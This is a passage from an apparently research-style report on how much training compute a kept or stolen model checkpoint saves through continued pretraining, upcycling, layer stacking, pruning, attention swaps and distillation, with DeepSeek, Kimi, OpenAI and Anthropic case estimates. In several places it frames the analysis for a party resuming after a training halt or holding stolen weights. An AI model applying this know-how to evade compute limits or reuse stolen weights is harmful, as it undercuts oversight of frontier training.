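Models whose learning rate was still high when the first run ended reached a lower loss on the new text, with or without re-warming. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that developers publish an undecayed version of their models, as Arcee AI did with *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, found no benefit in starting from earlier checkpoints, but those checkpoints had also trained on less text, which may have outweighed any benefit from their higher learning rate.

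The same law also implies that if the first run was long enough, or the new text is different enough, the loss on old text never returns to its starting value, however long the new run lasts. Careless continued training can do the most harm to thoroughly trained checkpoints, such as those of frontier models.

### Does long training make a model fragile?

Loss of plasticity, in which long training makes a model worse at learning, would be a serious objection to reusing old weights. It may explain OpenAI Five's plateau, but the Mila experiments showed no sign of it. If the model had lost plasticity, its earlier checkpoints should have adapted better than its last one, and they did not.

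Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, describe a different problem, in which the model still learns new things but loses more of its old abilities. They fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. The base model kept improving until its training ended at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on instructions, though, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3 percent worse at following instructions and about 2 percent worse on science questions than the 2.3-trillion-token version. It performed about as well as the version with half as much pretraining.

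To find out why, the researchers trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. At first, more pretraining improved a model faster than it increased this sensitivity, so the model with noise added also improved. Beyond some point, the sensitivity grew faster, and further pretraining made the model with noise added worse. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. Choosing the best learning rate for each model removed the problem on some tasks but not others.

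This probably doesn't affect larger models trained on amounts of text typical for their size. Springer and colleagues did not find it in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Those models were trained on up to about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model was trained on about 170 in its main pretraining stage. If the problem depends on this ratio, models like Olmo 3 are well below the range where it occurs, but nobody has established that it does depend on the ratio.

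In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute catastrophic overtraining mostly to the final lowering of the learning rate. They estimated each model's sharpness, meaning how strongly its predictions change when its weights change slightly. In two models with a long phase of constant learning rate, of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, sharpness stayed level until the developers lowered the rate, then rose steeply. In the 3-billion-parameter model, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

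Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Their explanation also fits OLMo-1B better than the small models in the earlier study. Those models were all trained until the learning rate decayed to zero, but the ones trained on more tokens were still more fragile, so the number of tokens probably matters as well.

Both studies fine-tuned their models briefly and without replay. A party that continued pretraining for hundreds of billions of tokens would have time to repair the resulting damage, and would be more likely to encounter the problem later, during post-training. Fine-tuning at a lower learning rate reduces forgetting, but sometimes the model then learns the new skill less well. Starting from an undecayed checkpoint should also help, which is another reason it is the most useful kind to keep.

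### Continuing from incomplete files

The Mila experiments support NVIDIA's finding that a long run does not need the old optimizer state. Ibrahim and colleagues discarded it whenever they changed data sets, and their resumed models still came close to the retrained ones. In the runs with a constant learning rate, the loss jumped after each reset and recovered immediately.

Losing the old training data is more serious because it rules out ordinary replay, but the owner needs to keep only a sample of it. One percent replay in the German run amounted to 2 billion tokens, or roughly 8 gigabytes of text at four characters per token.

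Someone who stole or downloaded a model's weights might not have its training data. Wang and colleagues faced a mild version of this problem with Llama 3.2 1B, because Meta has not released its training data. They used a public web collection as a stand-in for the old text, estimated the unknown details of the first run, and still predicted the loss accurately as they continued training the model. This shows that an outsider can monitor forgetting without the original data, but the study did not test how well replaying the stand-in text prevents it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the old model could write its own replay text, but they did not try it.

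Other methods need no old text. In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of the field, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe penalties on changing the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, and designs that freeze the old weights and train added modules. They judge that replay remains competitive at the scale of pretraining despite the storage it needs.

A party with only a post-trained model can be less sure of the result, because none of these experiments resumed pretraining from one. The closest evidence comes from Rofin and colleagues, who fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter base models on instruction data and found that all four lost general ability. The loss was larger at higher learning rates, so the quality of the starting point would depend on the learning rate the developer had used. More pretraining might restore the lost ability, but the party would probably have to post-train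 the model again afterwards. These tests did not include reinforcement learning, which is now a standard part of post-training, so they are a poor guide to how much ability a frontier model would have lost.

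## DeepSeek and Kimi: frontier-scale models built on earlier weights

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese companies that publish their models' weights, have continued training from old checkpoints using about a hundred times the compute of the Mila experiments. By the usual rule of thumb for estimating compute, some of these continuations added about a twentieth of the original run's compute, and one added nearly as much as the original run used. DeepSeek then pretrained a new generation of models, apparently from scratch. The smaller model in that generation beat the old one on most tests with about a third less compute.

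### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, present the model from which DeepSeek built its next several releases. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and its pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

According to the survey, training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. That works out to about 330 trillion operations a second per chip, or a third of the half-precision peak, a typical fraction for large runs.

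In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on the V3 base. It kept V3's network and trained the weights further, mainly by reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to each question, a grader gives each answer a reward r, and training compares the answers within the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, none scores better than the others, so the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs a base model that can already sometimes solve some of the problems.

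DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 39.2 percent for V3 after ordinary post-training. R1 reportedly took 147,000 H800-hours, or 5 percent of V3's total. R1's figure includes an experimental precursor, R1-Zero, and the preparation of fine-tuning data. Chip-hours are a better basis for this comparison than FLOP because, in reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating answers one token at a time and perform few operations while they wait for data from memory.

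### Longer documents and a new attention mechanism

DeepSeek made V3.1, released in August 2025, by pretraining the V3 base on about 840 billion more tokens so that the model could handle longer documents. V3.1 scored 66.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 45.4 percent for an updated V3 from March. Much of that gain probably came from new post-training, so it is weak evidence of how much the extra pretraining helped.

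The next step changed the network itself. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the team added sparse attention to the last version of V3.1 through continued training. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, which becomes expensive in long texts. DeepSeek added a small component, the "lightning indexer", that first gives each earlier token a rough score:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ w(t, j) × ReLU(q(t, j) · k(s))

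Here t is the current token and s is an earlier one. Each indexer head j multiplies a query vector q from the current token by a key vector k from the earlier one. ReLU turns negative results into zero, and w sets how much each head counts. The model then computes full attention over only the earlier tokens with the highest scores.

DeepSeek first trained the indexer on about 2 billion tokens to imitate the existing attention, keeping all the other weights fixed. It then trained the whole model on roughly 944 billion more tokens so that the rest of the network could adapt. In the experimental release of this design, the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, stayed at 85.0, and the score on AIME 2025 rose from 88.4 to 89.3. The training used about 6 percent of V3's pretraining compute and achieved the team's goal of reducing the computation needed to process long texts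 without losing ability.

Post-training took more. DeepSeek put V3.2's post-training budget at over a tenth of the cost of pretraining, at least twice R1's share.

### DeepSeek-V4 starts again

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, Flash and Pro, with the training setup of a new run. The learning rate rises over the first 2,000 steps, the batches start small, and the sequences start at 4,000 tokens. Flash trains with dense attention for its first trillion tokens before switching to sparse attention. The description of the setup does not mention V3's weights, which would not have fit Flash anyway because it has 43 layers instead of V3's 61 and each layer is narrower. Pro has the same depth and width as V3 but has more and larger experts and a different attention mechanism.

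DeepSeek kept much of V3's recipe. It built the new training data on top of V3's, reused the tokenizer with a few additions, and changed the design of the experts only slightly. OpenAI also kept much of its recipe when it retrained its Dota 2 system.

| Base model | Active parameters | MMLU-Pro | SimpleQA Verified | MultiLoKo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 37 billion | 65.5 | 28.3 | 38.7 |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 68.3 | 30.1 | 42.2 |
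| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 73.5 | 55.2 | 51.1 |

SimpleQA Verified tests factual recall, and MultiLoKo tests local knowledge in many languages. Flash's pretraining took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, while the V3.2 base took 3.7 × 10^24 over its three stages. The V4 team credits Flash's lead to its design, data and training methods, without separating their effects. Flash also trained on about twice as many tokens as the V3.2 base, which was feasible because it has fewer active parameters and so needs less compute per token.

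### Kimi K2 and its descendants

Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. For K2.5, Moonshot started from the K2 base, added a component so the model could read images, and trained it on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images, nearly as many as K2's original pretraining used. K2.5 scored 76.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 71.3 for K2 Thinking, a reasoning model Moonshot had built on K2. Here too, new post-training accounts for some of the gain.

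The maker of the Cursor code editor then built on K2.5, which Moonshot had trained with about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining on mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Before relying on this approach, the team tested it on a smaller Qwen model with three different amounts of continued pretraining. The versions with more continued pretraining also did better after reinforcement learning.

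Moonshot released K2.5 on January 27, 2026, K2.6 on April 20 and K3 on July 16, according to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study of how well models identify who wrote a text. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. K2 is much smaller, so Moonshot probably pretrained K3 from scratch, though it could have enlarged K2 instead.

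### The compute behind each step

| Model | Starting point | Active parameters | Tokens added | FLOP added | Share of the family's first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Scratch | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | V3 base | 37 billion | – | – | 5% (in chip-hours) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | V3 base | 37 billion | 0.84 trillion | 1.9 × 10^23 | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | V3.1 | 37 billion | 0.945 trillion | 2.1 × 10^23 | 6% |
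| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Apparently scratch | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apparently scratch | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 295% |
| Kimi K2 | Scratch | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | K2 base | 32 billion | 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10^24 | 97% |

The figures for R1, V3.1, V3.2 and the two Kimi models come from reported totals that are less well sourced than those for V3 and V4. Except for R1, the table covers only pretraining and continued pretraining.

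The 6 percent for V3.1 is probably too low, because the rule leaves out attention, the work of comparing tokens with one another. Attention is a minor part of the computation at V3's original sequence length of 4,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the longest that V3.1 trained on, V3's dimensions imply that full attention takes more than four times as many operations per token as the rest of the network. If long documents filled the sequences, V3.1's extension took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 15 percent of V3's run counted the same way. The estimate for V3.2 is too low for the same reason.

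Even an accurate share would not be the saving, since nobody has trained a second V3.2 or K2.5 from scratch for comparison.

Repeating all three stages of V3.2's training from scratch would take 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so starting from earlier weights saved 94 percent of the compute. Even if better methods had halved the from-scratch requirement, the saving would still have been 89 percent, because the added run was so small. But V3.2's continued training also had a modest goal, which was to preserve V3.1's ability.

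How much K2.5 saved by starting from K2 depends on how many tokens a fresh model would have needed. The saving was 51 percent if a fresh model needed all 30.5 trillion tokens, 25 percent if 20 trillion well-chosen tokens would have been enough, and nothing if 15 trillion would have been enough. V4-Flash is a reason to take the lower figures seriously, since its better recipe made up for all the compute in the older model's weights. Moonshot may have had other reasons to continue from K2, such as the lower risk of building on a network that already trained stably.

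### Did OpenAI's models share a base?

Companies that keep their weights private rarely disclose which checkpoint a model started from. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, provides some indirect evidence in the form of the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The data covers 13 base models, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026).

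Anthropic compared some of these losses with scores on AECI, its internal index of overall capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later, so two models built on one base should have the same loss. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, and o3's is very close. The simplest explanation is that all three came from one base model, perhaps with a little more pretraining before o3.

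Similar losses don't prove this, however, because two separate runs of similar quality can end at nearly the same loss. OpenAI puts GPT-4's loss at about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), which is within 0.01 of the loss for GPT-4o, a model OpenAI presented as newly trained.

If the three models did share a base, later training raised the index by 22 points while the base hardly changed, much as R1 improved on V3. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. It warns that the AECI scores came from different test configurations, so small differences may mean little.

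In 2026 the base models themselves began to improve faster. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov infers from the published curves that OpenAI and Anthropic are probably both continuing to pretrain existing models. Continued pretraining can produce falling losses of this kind. When Cursor trained K2.5 on more code, the model's loss on Cursor's own codebase fell steadily. But new base models with better methods would lower the loss too, so we can't tell from the curves how much each contributed.

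### Does Anthropic's compute figure include old training?

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. Some of these models advanced the frontier when they came out. Nesov points out that because the statement covers only "most" models, the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

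According to backslashN, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the count includes post-training. It is unclear whether it also includes compute inherited from an earlier model. Suppose a base model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP and its successor continued from it with another 3 × 10^25. The successor's own run would be far below 10^26 FLOP, but its weights would reflect 1.1 × 10^26. If Anthropic counted only new training, every model in such a series could stay under 10^26 FLOP while the total compute behind the weights kept growing.

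Anthropic may have counted both the original training run and any later training. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish discussed the figure in connection with SB 53, a California law that applies to models above 10^26 FLOP. That law counts later training as part of a model's compute. Someone comparing Claude models with its threshold would naturally do the same, but this is only an inference. Even a full count of that kind might leave out the compute of a larger model that served as a teacher.

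Estimates of how much training compute a stolen or retained Claude checkpoint would save depend on whether compute counts include the training of earlier weights. If they do, 10^26 FLOP is an upper limit on all the training behind the weights of most 2026 models; otherwise, it is an upper limit on only the last step.

### Why developers still start afresh

A developer with more chips than last time has less to lose by discarding old weights. For V4-Pro, the bound from inherited compute is

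saving ≤ 3.7 × 10^24 / 9.7 × 10^24 = 38 percent

DeepSeek could have saved at most that much by continuing from V3.2, and probably less after converting the weights. Training from scratch let the team choose a new design and use its best data from the first token. The team also switched to training most of the weights with Muon, an optimizer that it says converges faster and is more stable.

Developers also consider the cost of running a model for years. Flash has 13 billion active parameters to V3.2's 37 billion, so it needs about a third of the computation per token, excluding attention. With a million tokens of context, even V4-Pro needs only 27 percent of V3.2's operations for each new token and a tenth of the memory for earlier text. A team can add one such improvement, sparse attention, to a trained model, but ordinary continued pretraining can't make the model smaller.

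Fast progress in methods makes old weights obsolete sooner. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, an improvement that OpenAI's base models made about every two months at the pace Cotra and Denain estimate for 2026. But a new, larger pretraining run can disappoint. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts how GPT-4.5 fell short of expectations in early 2025, and how GPT-5 then broke the pattern of each GPT model using about a hundred times the pretraining compute of the last. Anyone deciding whether to pretrain a new base has to weigh the chance that it will be no better than the old one with more post-training.

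Old weights can also carry problems into new training. During V4's pretraining, the loss sometimes spiked, and returning to an earlier checkpoint stopped the spikes only temporarily. Training became stable after DeepSeek limited extreme values inside the network and changed how tokens were assigned to experts.

Most of these reasons would be weaker for a party coming out of a halt. It might have fewer chips than the original developer and few new methods, and it would care less about the cost of serving millions of users. With 10^24 FLOP, it could repeat V3.1's extension or V3.2's change of attention mechanism, but it could not pretrain even V4-Flash.

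## Changing the size or design of a kept model

DeepSeek could not have loaded V3's weights into V4-Flash, but developers have several ways to convert a trained model into a larger, smaller or differently built one. Reusing a checkpoint therefore does not necessarily tie a developer to an old design. The conversion usually takes little compute. The overall saving depends on how long the converted model then has to train, and on whether the compute used to train the original model is counted.

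A party coming out of a halt has already paid to train its old models, so that cost shouldn't affect whether it converts one. The cost does matter to a developer starting with nothing that is deciding whether to train one model in order to convert it into another.

### From a dense model to a mixture of experts

Besides attention, each layer of a typical language model has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and holds most of the weights. A dense model uses all these weights for every token. In *Sparse Upcycling* (2022), Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues converted dense models into mixtures of experts. In half of the layers, they replaced the feed-forward part with identical copies of it, usually 32, which became the experts. They added a router, a small, randomly initialized network that matches tokens with experts, and copied everything else unchanged. Then they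 continued training so that the copies could specialize.

The conversion need not change the model's output at first. Suppose the router sends a token to two experts and weights their answers 0.7 and 0.3. Both experts still compute the same function f, so

0.7 f(x) + 0.3 f(x) = f(x)

This works only if the router's weights add up to 1. Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that forcing them to do so hurt their language models, so they accepted an initial drop in quality.

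The method worked well when little compute was available for further training. One image model needed 58 percent more training to improve by a point on a standard test if it stayed dense, but only 13 percent more if it was converted to a mixture of experts. The team also trained a mixture of experts from scratch, based on the small language model T5 Base. It caught up with the converted model once each had received new training that used about 120 percent as much compute as the dense model's original training.

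NVIDIA has since built upcycling into its training software, as *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes. The software can also split each feed-forward part into smaller experts and set up the router so that the new model's output initially matches the dense model's. A model's owner therefore no longer has to work out the conversion alone, as OpenAI had to with its Dota 2 system.

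### OLMo-1B: a head start that ran out

*OLMoE* (2024) describes a test with a less favorable result. The researchers took OLMo-1B, a dense model with about a billion parameters, after 2 trillion tokens of training and converted it into a mixture of eight experts, two of them active for each token. They then trained it on another 610 billion tokens and trained a model of the same design from scratch on the same number.

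The usual rule converts the token counts to FLOP. With two of eight experts active, the converted model uses about 1.75 times as many parameters per token as the dense one, according to *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025).

| | Tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited from OLMo-1B | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| Added when the fresh model caught up | 500 billion | 5.3 × 10^21 |
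| Added by the end of the test | 610 billion | 6.4 × 10^21 |

At the moment of conversion, the old weights saved all the compute needed to reach OLMo-1B's level. After 500 billion more tokens they saved nothing, because the fresh model had caught up using the same amount of new compute, and by about 600 billion tokens it was ahead. The simple bound C_0 / C_s would have allowed a saving of 100 percent, since the inherited compute was more than twice what the fresh model had used to catch up.

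*OLMoE* puts the catch-up point at 25 percent of the dense model's compute, but that figure compares tokens. In FLOP, it is about 44 percent. Either way, it is far below the 120 percent that Komatsuzaki and colleagues found. (Both *OLMoE* and Liew and colleagues interpret the 120 percent as a from-scratch run of 2.4 trillion tokens matching a converted model with only 0.4 trillion added. The original chart gives both models the same amount of new training.)

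*OLMoE* suggests that OLMo-1B may have trained for too long. After 2,000 tokens per parameter, its weights were probably close to ideal for a dense model, which would have kept the copied experts from diverging much. Adding noise to the copies did not help. OLMo-1B also lacked a normalization step that makes training more stable, and its weights were initialized in a less stable way. An owner might add the normalization step later, as Marin did, but can't change the initialization. The fresh model in the test shared these flaws, so one with a better design would probably have caught up sooner. The OLMoE team trained its final model from scratch on 5 trillion tokens.

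### Why upcycling fades

Liew and colleagues tried to explain the conflicting results by training dense models of up to a billion parameters for different lengths of time, converting them, and training the results further. They found that the loss L followed

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

D₁ is the number of tokens the dense model trained on, D₂ is the number added after conversion, and the other letters are fitted positive constants. Increasing D₁ lowers the starting loss, but it also reduces the magnitude of the exponent on D₂, so each doubling of the new data lowers the loss by less.

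For a billion-parameter model with eight experts, Liew and colleagues put the break-even point at about 4 billion tokens, below which upcycling is more efficient than training from scratch. This is far lower than the 500 billion tokens in the *OLMoE* test, but the calculation assumes that the dense model was trained on only as many tokens as the new run adds. A frontier checkpoint would already have been trained on far more.

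The fitted law is also unreliable that far beyond its data, which covered runs of up to a few hundred billion tokens. With constants for OLMo-1B's size and its 2 trillion tokens, the law predicts that the fresh model would still be slightly behind after 500 billion tokens, but the real one had caught up by then.

Liew and colleagues found that a developer with a fixed amount of compute and no existing model does better by training either a dense model or a mixture of experts from scratch than by training a dense model first and then upcycling it into a mixture of experts.

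More recent recipes try to make the experts diverge sooner. *Marco-MoE* (2026) uses one that resets part of each copied expert to random values, and reports that upcycling made pretraining converge much faster. That result doesn't show how long a model trained from scratch would take to catch up. Many leading models, including DeepSeek's and Kimi's, are already mixtures of experts, so their owners would be more likely to enlarge them than to upcycle them.

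### Adding layers and experts

The simplest way to enlarge a model is to repeat its layers. *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) tests this on dense models. The researchers trained a small model with a quarter of the intended layers on 10 billion tokens, stacked four copies of it, and trained the result. A 7-billion-parameter model made this way needed 194 billion tokens to match the loss of one trained from scratch on 300 billion. The paper reports this as a 54.6 percent speedup, which means 35 percent less compute.

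That saving already accounts for the compute used to train the small model, which was equivalent to training the full-size model on only 2.5 billion tokens. By the simple bound, inheriting so little compute could have saved less than 1 percent. Stacking is therefore better understood as a more efficient way to train any deep model. A party with no checkpoint could get nearly the same benefit by training the small model first, which would take under 1 percent of the compute.

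Unlike OpenAI's surgery, stacking initially changes the small model's behavior, yet it beat methods that preserve it. Making the layers wider brought no gain over training from scratch. The advantage of stacking also shrank in longer runs. For a model with 410 million parameters, the speedup fell from 53 percent (a saving of about 35 percent) at 400 billion tokens to 31 percent (a saving of about 24 percent) at 700 billion.

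A retained frontier model would have trained for much longer than these small models. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sunk Costs*, studied that case, using models that were already mixtures of experts. They found that the order of the copied layers matters once a model is well trained. Its weights tend to grow larger from the early layers to the late ones, and stacking puts an early layer directly after a late one. It is better to repeat each layer in place:

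stacking: 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3

repeating in place: 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3

In one test, the team took checkpoints from different points in the training of a 3-billion-parameter model, doubled their layers, and gave each 3 × 10^20 FLOP of further training. Average accuracy was 38.8 percent for a large model trained from scratch with that compute, 42.1 percent for the model grown from the earliest checkpoint, and 49.0 percent for the best model grown from a late checkpoint. The gains leveled off for checkpoints saved after the learning rate began to fall, which is another reason to keep an undecayed checkpoint.

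The largest test began with a 17-billion-parameter model trained with 7 × 10^21 FLOP. The team doubled the number of layers, trained the model on 300 billion tokens, then doubled the number of experts and trained it on another 100 billion. The resulting 70-billion-parameter model averaged 64.2 percent, compared with 58.0 percent for a model trained from scratch with the same compute as this additional training.

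This 6.2-point lead doesn't account for the compute used to train the original model. In the smaller experiments, the team also compared models at equal total compute, including the original's. Growth then did about as well as training from scratch or slightly better, except when it started so late that little compute remained for the larger model. So the old compute kept roughly its full value, provided that the new run's size was at least of the same order of magnitude. OLMo-1B's compute lost more of its value, possibly in part because OLMo-1B had trained on about seven times as many tokens per active parameter as the 17-billion-parameter model.

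### Pruning a large model into a smaller one

NVIDIA's method for shrinking a model, Minitron, identifies the least important parts, removes them, and retrains the rest to imitate the original model's outputs. This retraining works better than ordinary training on text. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) introduced the method and describes how NVIDIA used it to prune a 15-billion-parameter model to 8 billion and 4 billion parameters. The 8-billion version needed a fortieth of the tokens that NVIDIA had used to train an earlier model of that size. According to *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which describes a Polish model made the same way, Minitron models scored up to 16 percent higher on MMLU than models of equal size trained from scratch.

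*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes shrinking a 12-billion-parameter model, trained on 20 trillion tokens, to 9 billion parameters. The team ranked the layers by removing each one in turn and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. It ranked individual neurons by running 1,024 samples through the network and recording how strongly each neuron responded. It then cut the model from 62 layers to 56 and narrowed the remaining layers.

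After pruning, the base model needed about 480 billion tokens of retraining. This took about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, including the compute to run the 12-billion-parameter teacher. Training a 9-billion-parameter model from scratch on all 20 trillion tokens would take 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so starting from the larger model saved about 96 percent of the compute. Nobody trained that model for comparison, but the reasoning version of the pruned model performed about as well as its parent on most benchmarks.

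A team can cut only so many layers, because scores fall as more are removed. After brief retraining, a 56-layer version averaged 51.5 percent on reasoning tests, a 54-layer version 47.4 percent and a 52-layer version 44.9 percent.

Other projects needed even less retraining. *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports that NVIDIA cut a 56-billion-parameter model to 47 billion without losing accuracy, using about a three-hundredth of the tokens needed to train from scratch. *Star Elastic* (2026) describes a single run of 160 billion tokens that produced two smaller models inside a 30-billion-parameter parent. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that the parent was pretrained on 25 trillion tokens. For *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), a team removed between 16 and 272 of the 512 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer of a larger model. Retraining took about 64 hours on 128 chips.

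Relative to model size, pruning takes the least compute of these conversions, but it mostly preserves a model's abilities and rarely adds to them. It helps a party run a kept model on fewer or weaker chips, or train it further with less computation per token. A party that wants to surpass its old model would still need to train the pruned model further.

### New attention, new tokenizer

Ordinary attention needs more computation for each new token as a text gets longer. Linear attention avoids this by keeping a running summary of fixed size, but it loses some detail. Developers can switch a trained model from ordinary to linear attention. *MiniCPM-SALA* (2026) describes how a Chinese team did so with a checkpoint of its MiniCPM-4.0 model that had trained on 7 trillion tokens. The team switched three-quarters of the layers to linear attention and later turned on sparse attention in the rest.

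To make the swap, the team trained only the new linear layers, using 1.3 billion tokens. It then trained the whole model on about 2 trillion tokens, including fine-tuning. That is a quarter of the 8 trillion used to train MiniCPM-4.0 from scratch, so the team claims a 75 percent saving. The new model averaged 76.5 percent on standard tests, compared with 76.1 for MiniCPM-4.1, from the same family, but it scored almost six points lower on MMLU-Pro. It processed long texts up to 3.5 times as fast as Qwen3-8B, a similar full-attention model.

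Other conversions used much less training. According to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), the LoLCATs method converted models of up to 405 billion parameters with only 40 million tokens. But LoLCATs was evaluated on only one long-text data set, at lengths up to 8,000 tokens. Methods that aim to recover a model's full abilities have generally needed significant continued pretraining, according to *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026). Even when changing the mechanism takes little training, restoring everything that depended on it can take hundreds of billions of tokens, as it did for DeepSeek-V3.2.

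A new tokenizer causes a different problem, because the model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. *Bolmo* (2025) identifies finding embeddings for the new tokens as the main difficulty. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave Llama 3.2 3B the tokenizer of another model, Qwen2, and trained it to imitate its original version. It recovered most of its general knowledge but not its ability to follow instructions. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (Bao, Leng and colleagues, 2026) converts models to read raw bytes instead of tokens. The converted models kept most of the originals' performance after training on about 125 billion bytes, or roughly 30 billion tokens of English text.

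### When to convert and when to start over

| Conversion | Saving if the original is free | If the original's cost is included |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B to a mixture of experts | 100% at first, none after 500 billion tokens | None: 3.3 times the compute of a fresh model at the catch-up point |
| Small model stacked to 7 billion parameters | 36% | 35% |
| Nemotron Nano 2, from 12 to 9 billion parameters | About 96% | None: about 40% more compute than training the small model directly |
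| MiniCPM-4.0 to mostly linear attention | 75% | None: 9 trillion tokens instead of 8 trillion |

The last two rows are calculated as if a fresh model would need as many tokens as the original family did. With better data or methods, it might need fewer, and the savings would be smaller.

An owner can therefore change a kept model's attention, number of layers or number of experts, or make it moderately smaller, without losing most of what it has learned. Replacing the tokenizer is riskier, and widening a dense model seems to bring little benefit. No conversion can change how the original run started or let the old model train on better data from the start.

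Whether to reuse an old model's weights depends more on how much new training the owner plans than on whether the weights can be made to fit the new design. In the two upcycling tests, a model trained from scratch caught up after new training equal to 44 and 120 percent of the compute used to train the old model. If the same proportions held for a checkpoint trained with 10^26 FLOP, the advantage of reusing it would disappear after between 4 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP of new training. This estimate extrapolates across several orders of magnitude from models of about a billion parameters or less, and growing a mixture of experts may keep its advantage for longer. But in most of these experiments, the advantage shrinks as new training increases. An owner of such a checkpoint with 10^25 FLOP available for new training should convert the old model, while one with 10^27 would probably do better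 to choose a new design and start from random weights.

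## Distillation from a kept teacher into a successor

A developer who trains a new model from random weights can still use the old model as a teacher. The student inherits none of the teacher's weights, so the two can differ in size and design. How much compute distillation saves depends on whether the teacher is already trained and how far the developer wants the student to surpass it.

### What a teacher adds to the text

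In ordinary pretraining, the target at each position is the one token that came next in the text. A teacher supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the student learns to match all of them. The loss at one position is

distillation loss = −Σ p(a) × ln q(a)

Here p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, the text so far is "The cat sat on the", and the next token is "mat".

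| | mat | floor | moon | Ordinary loss | Distillation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
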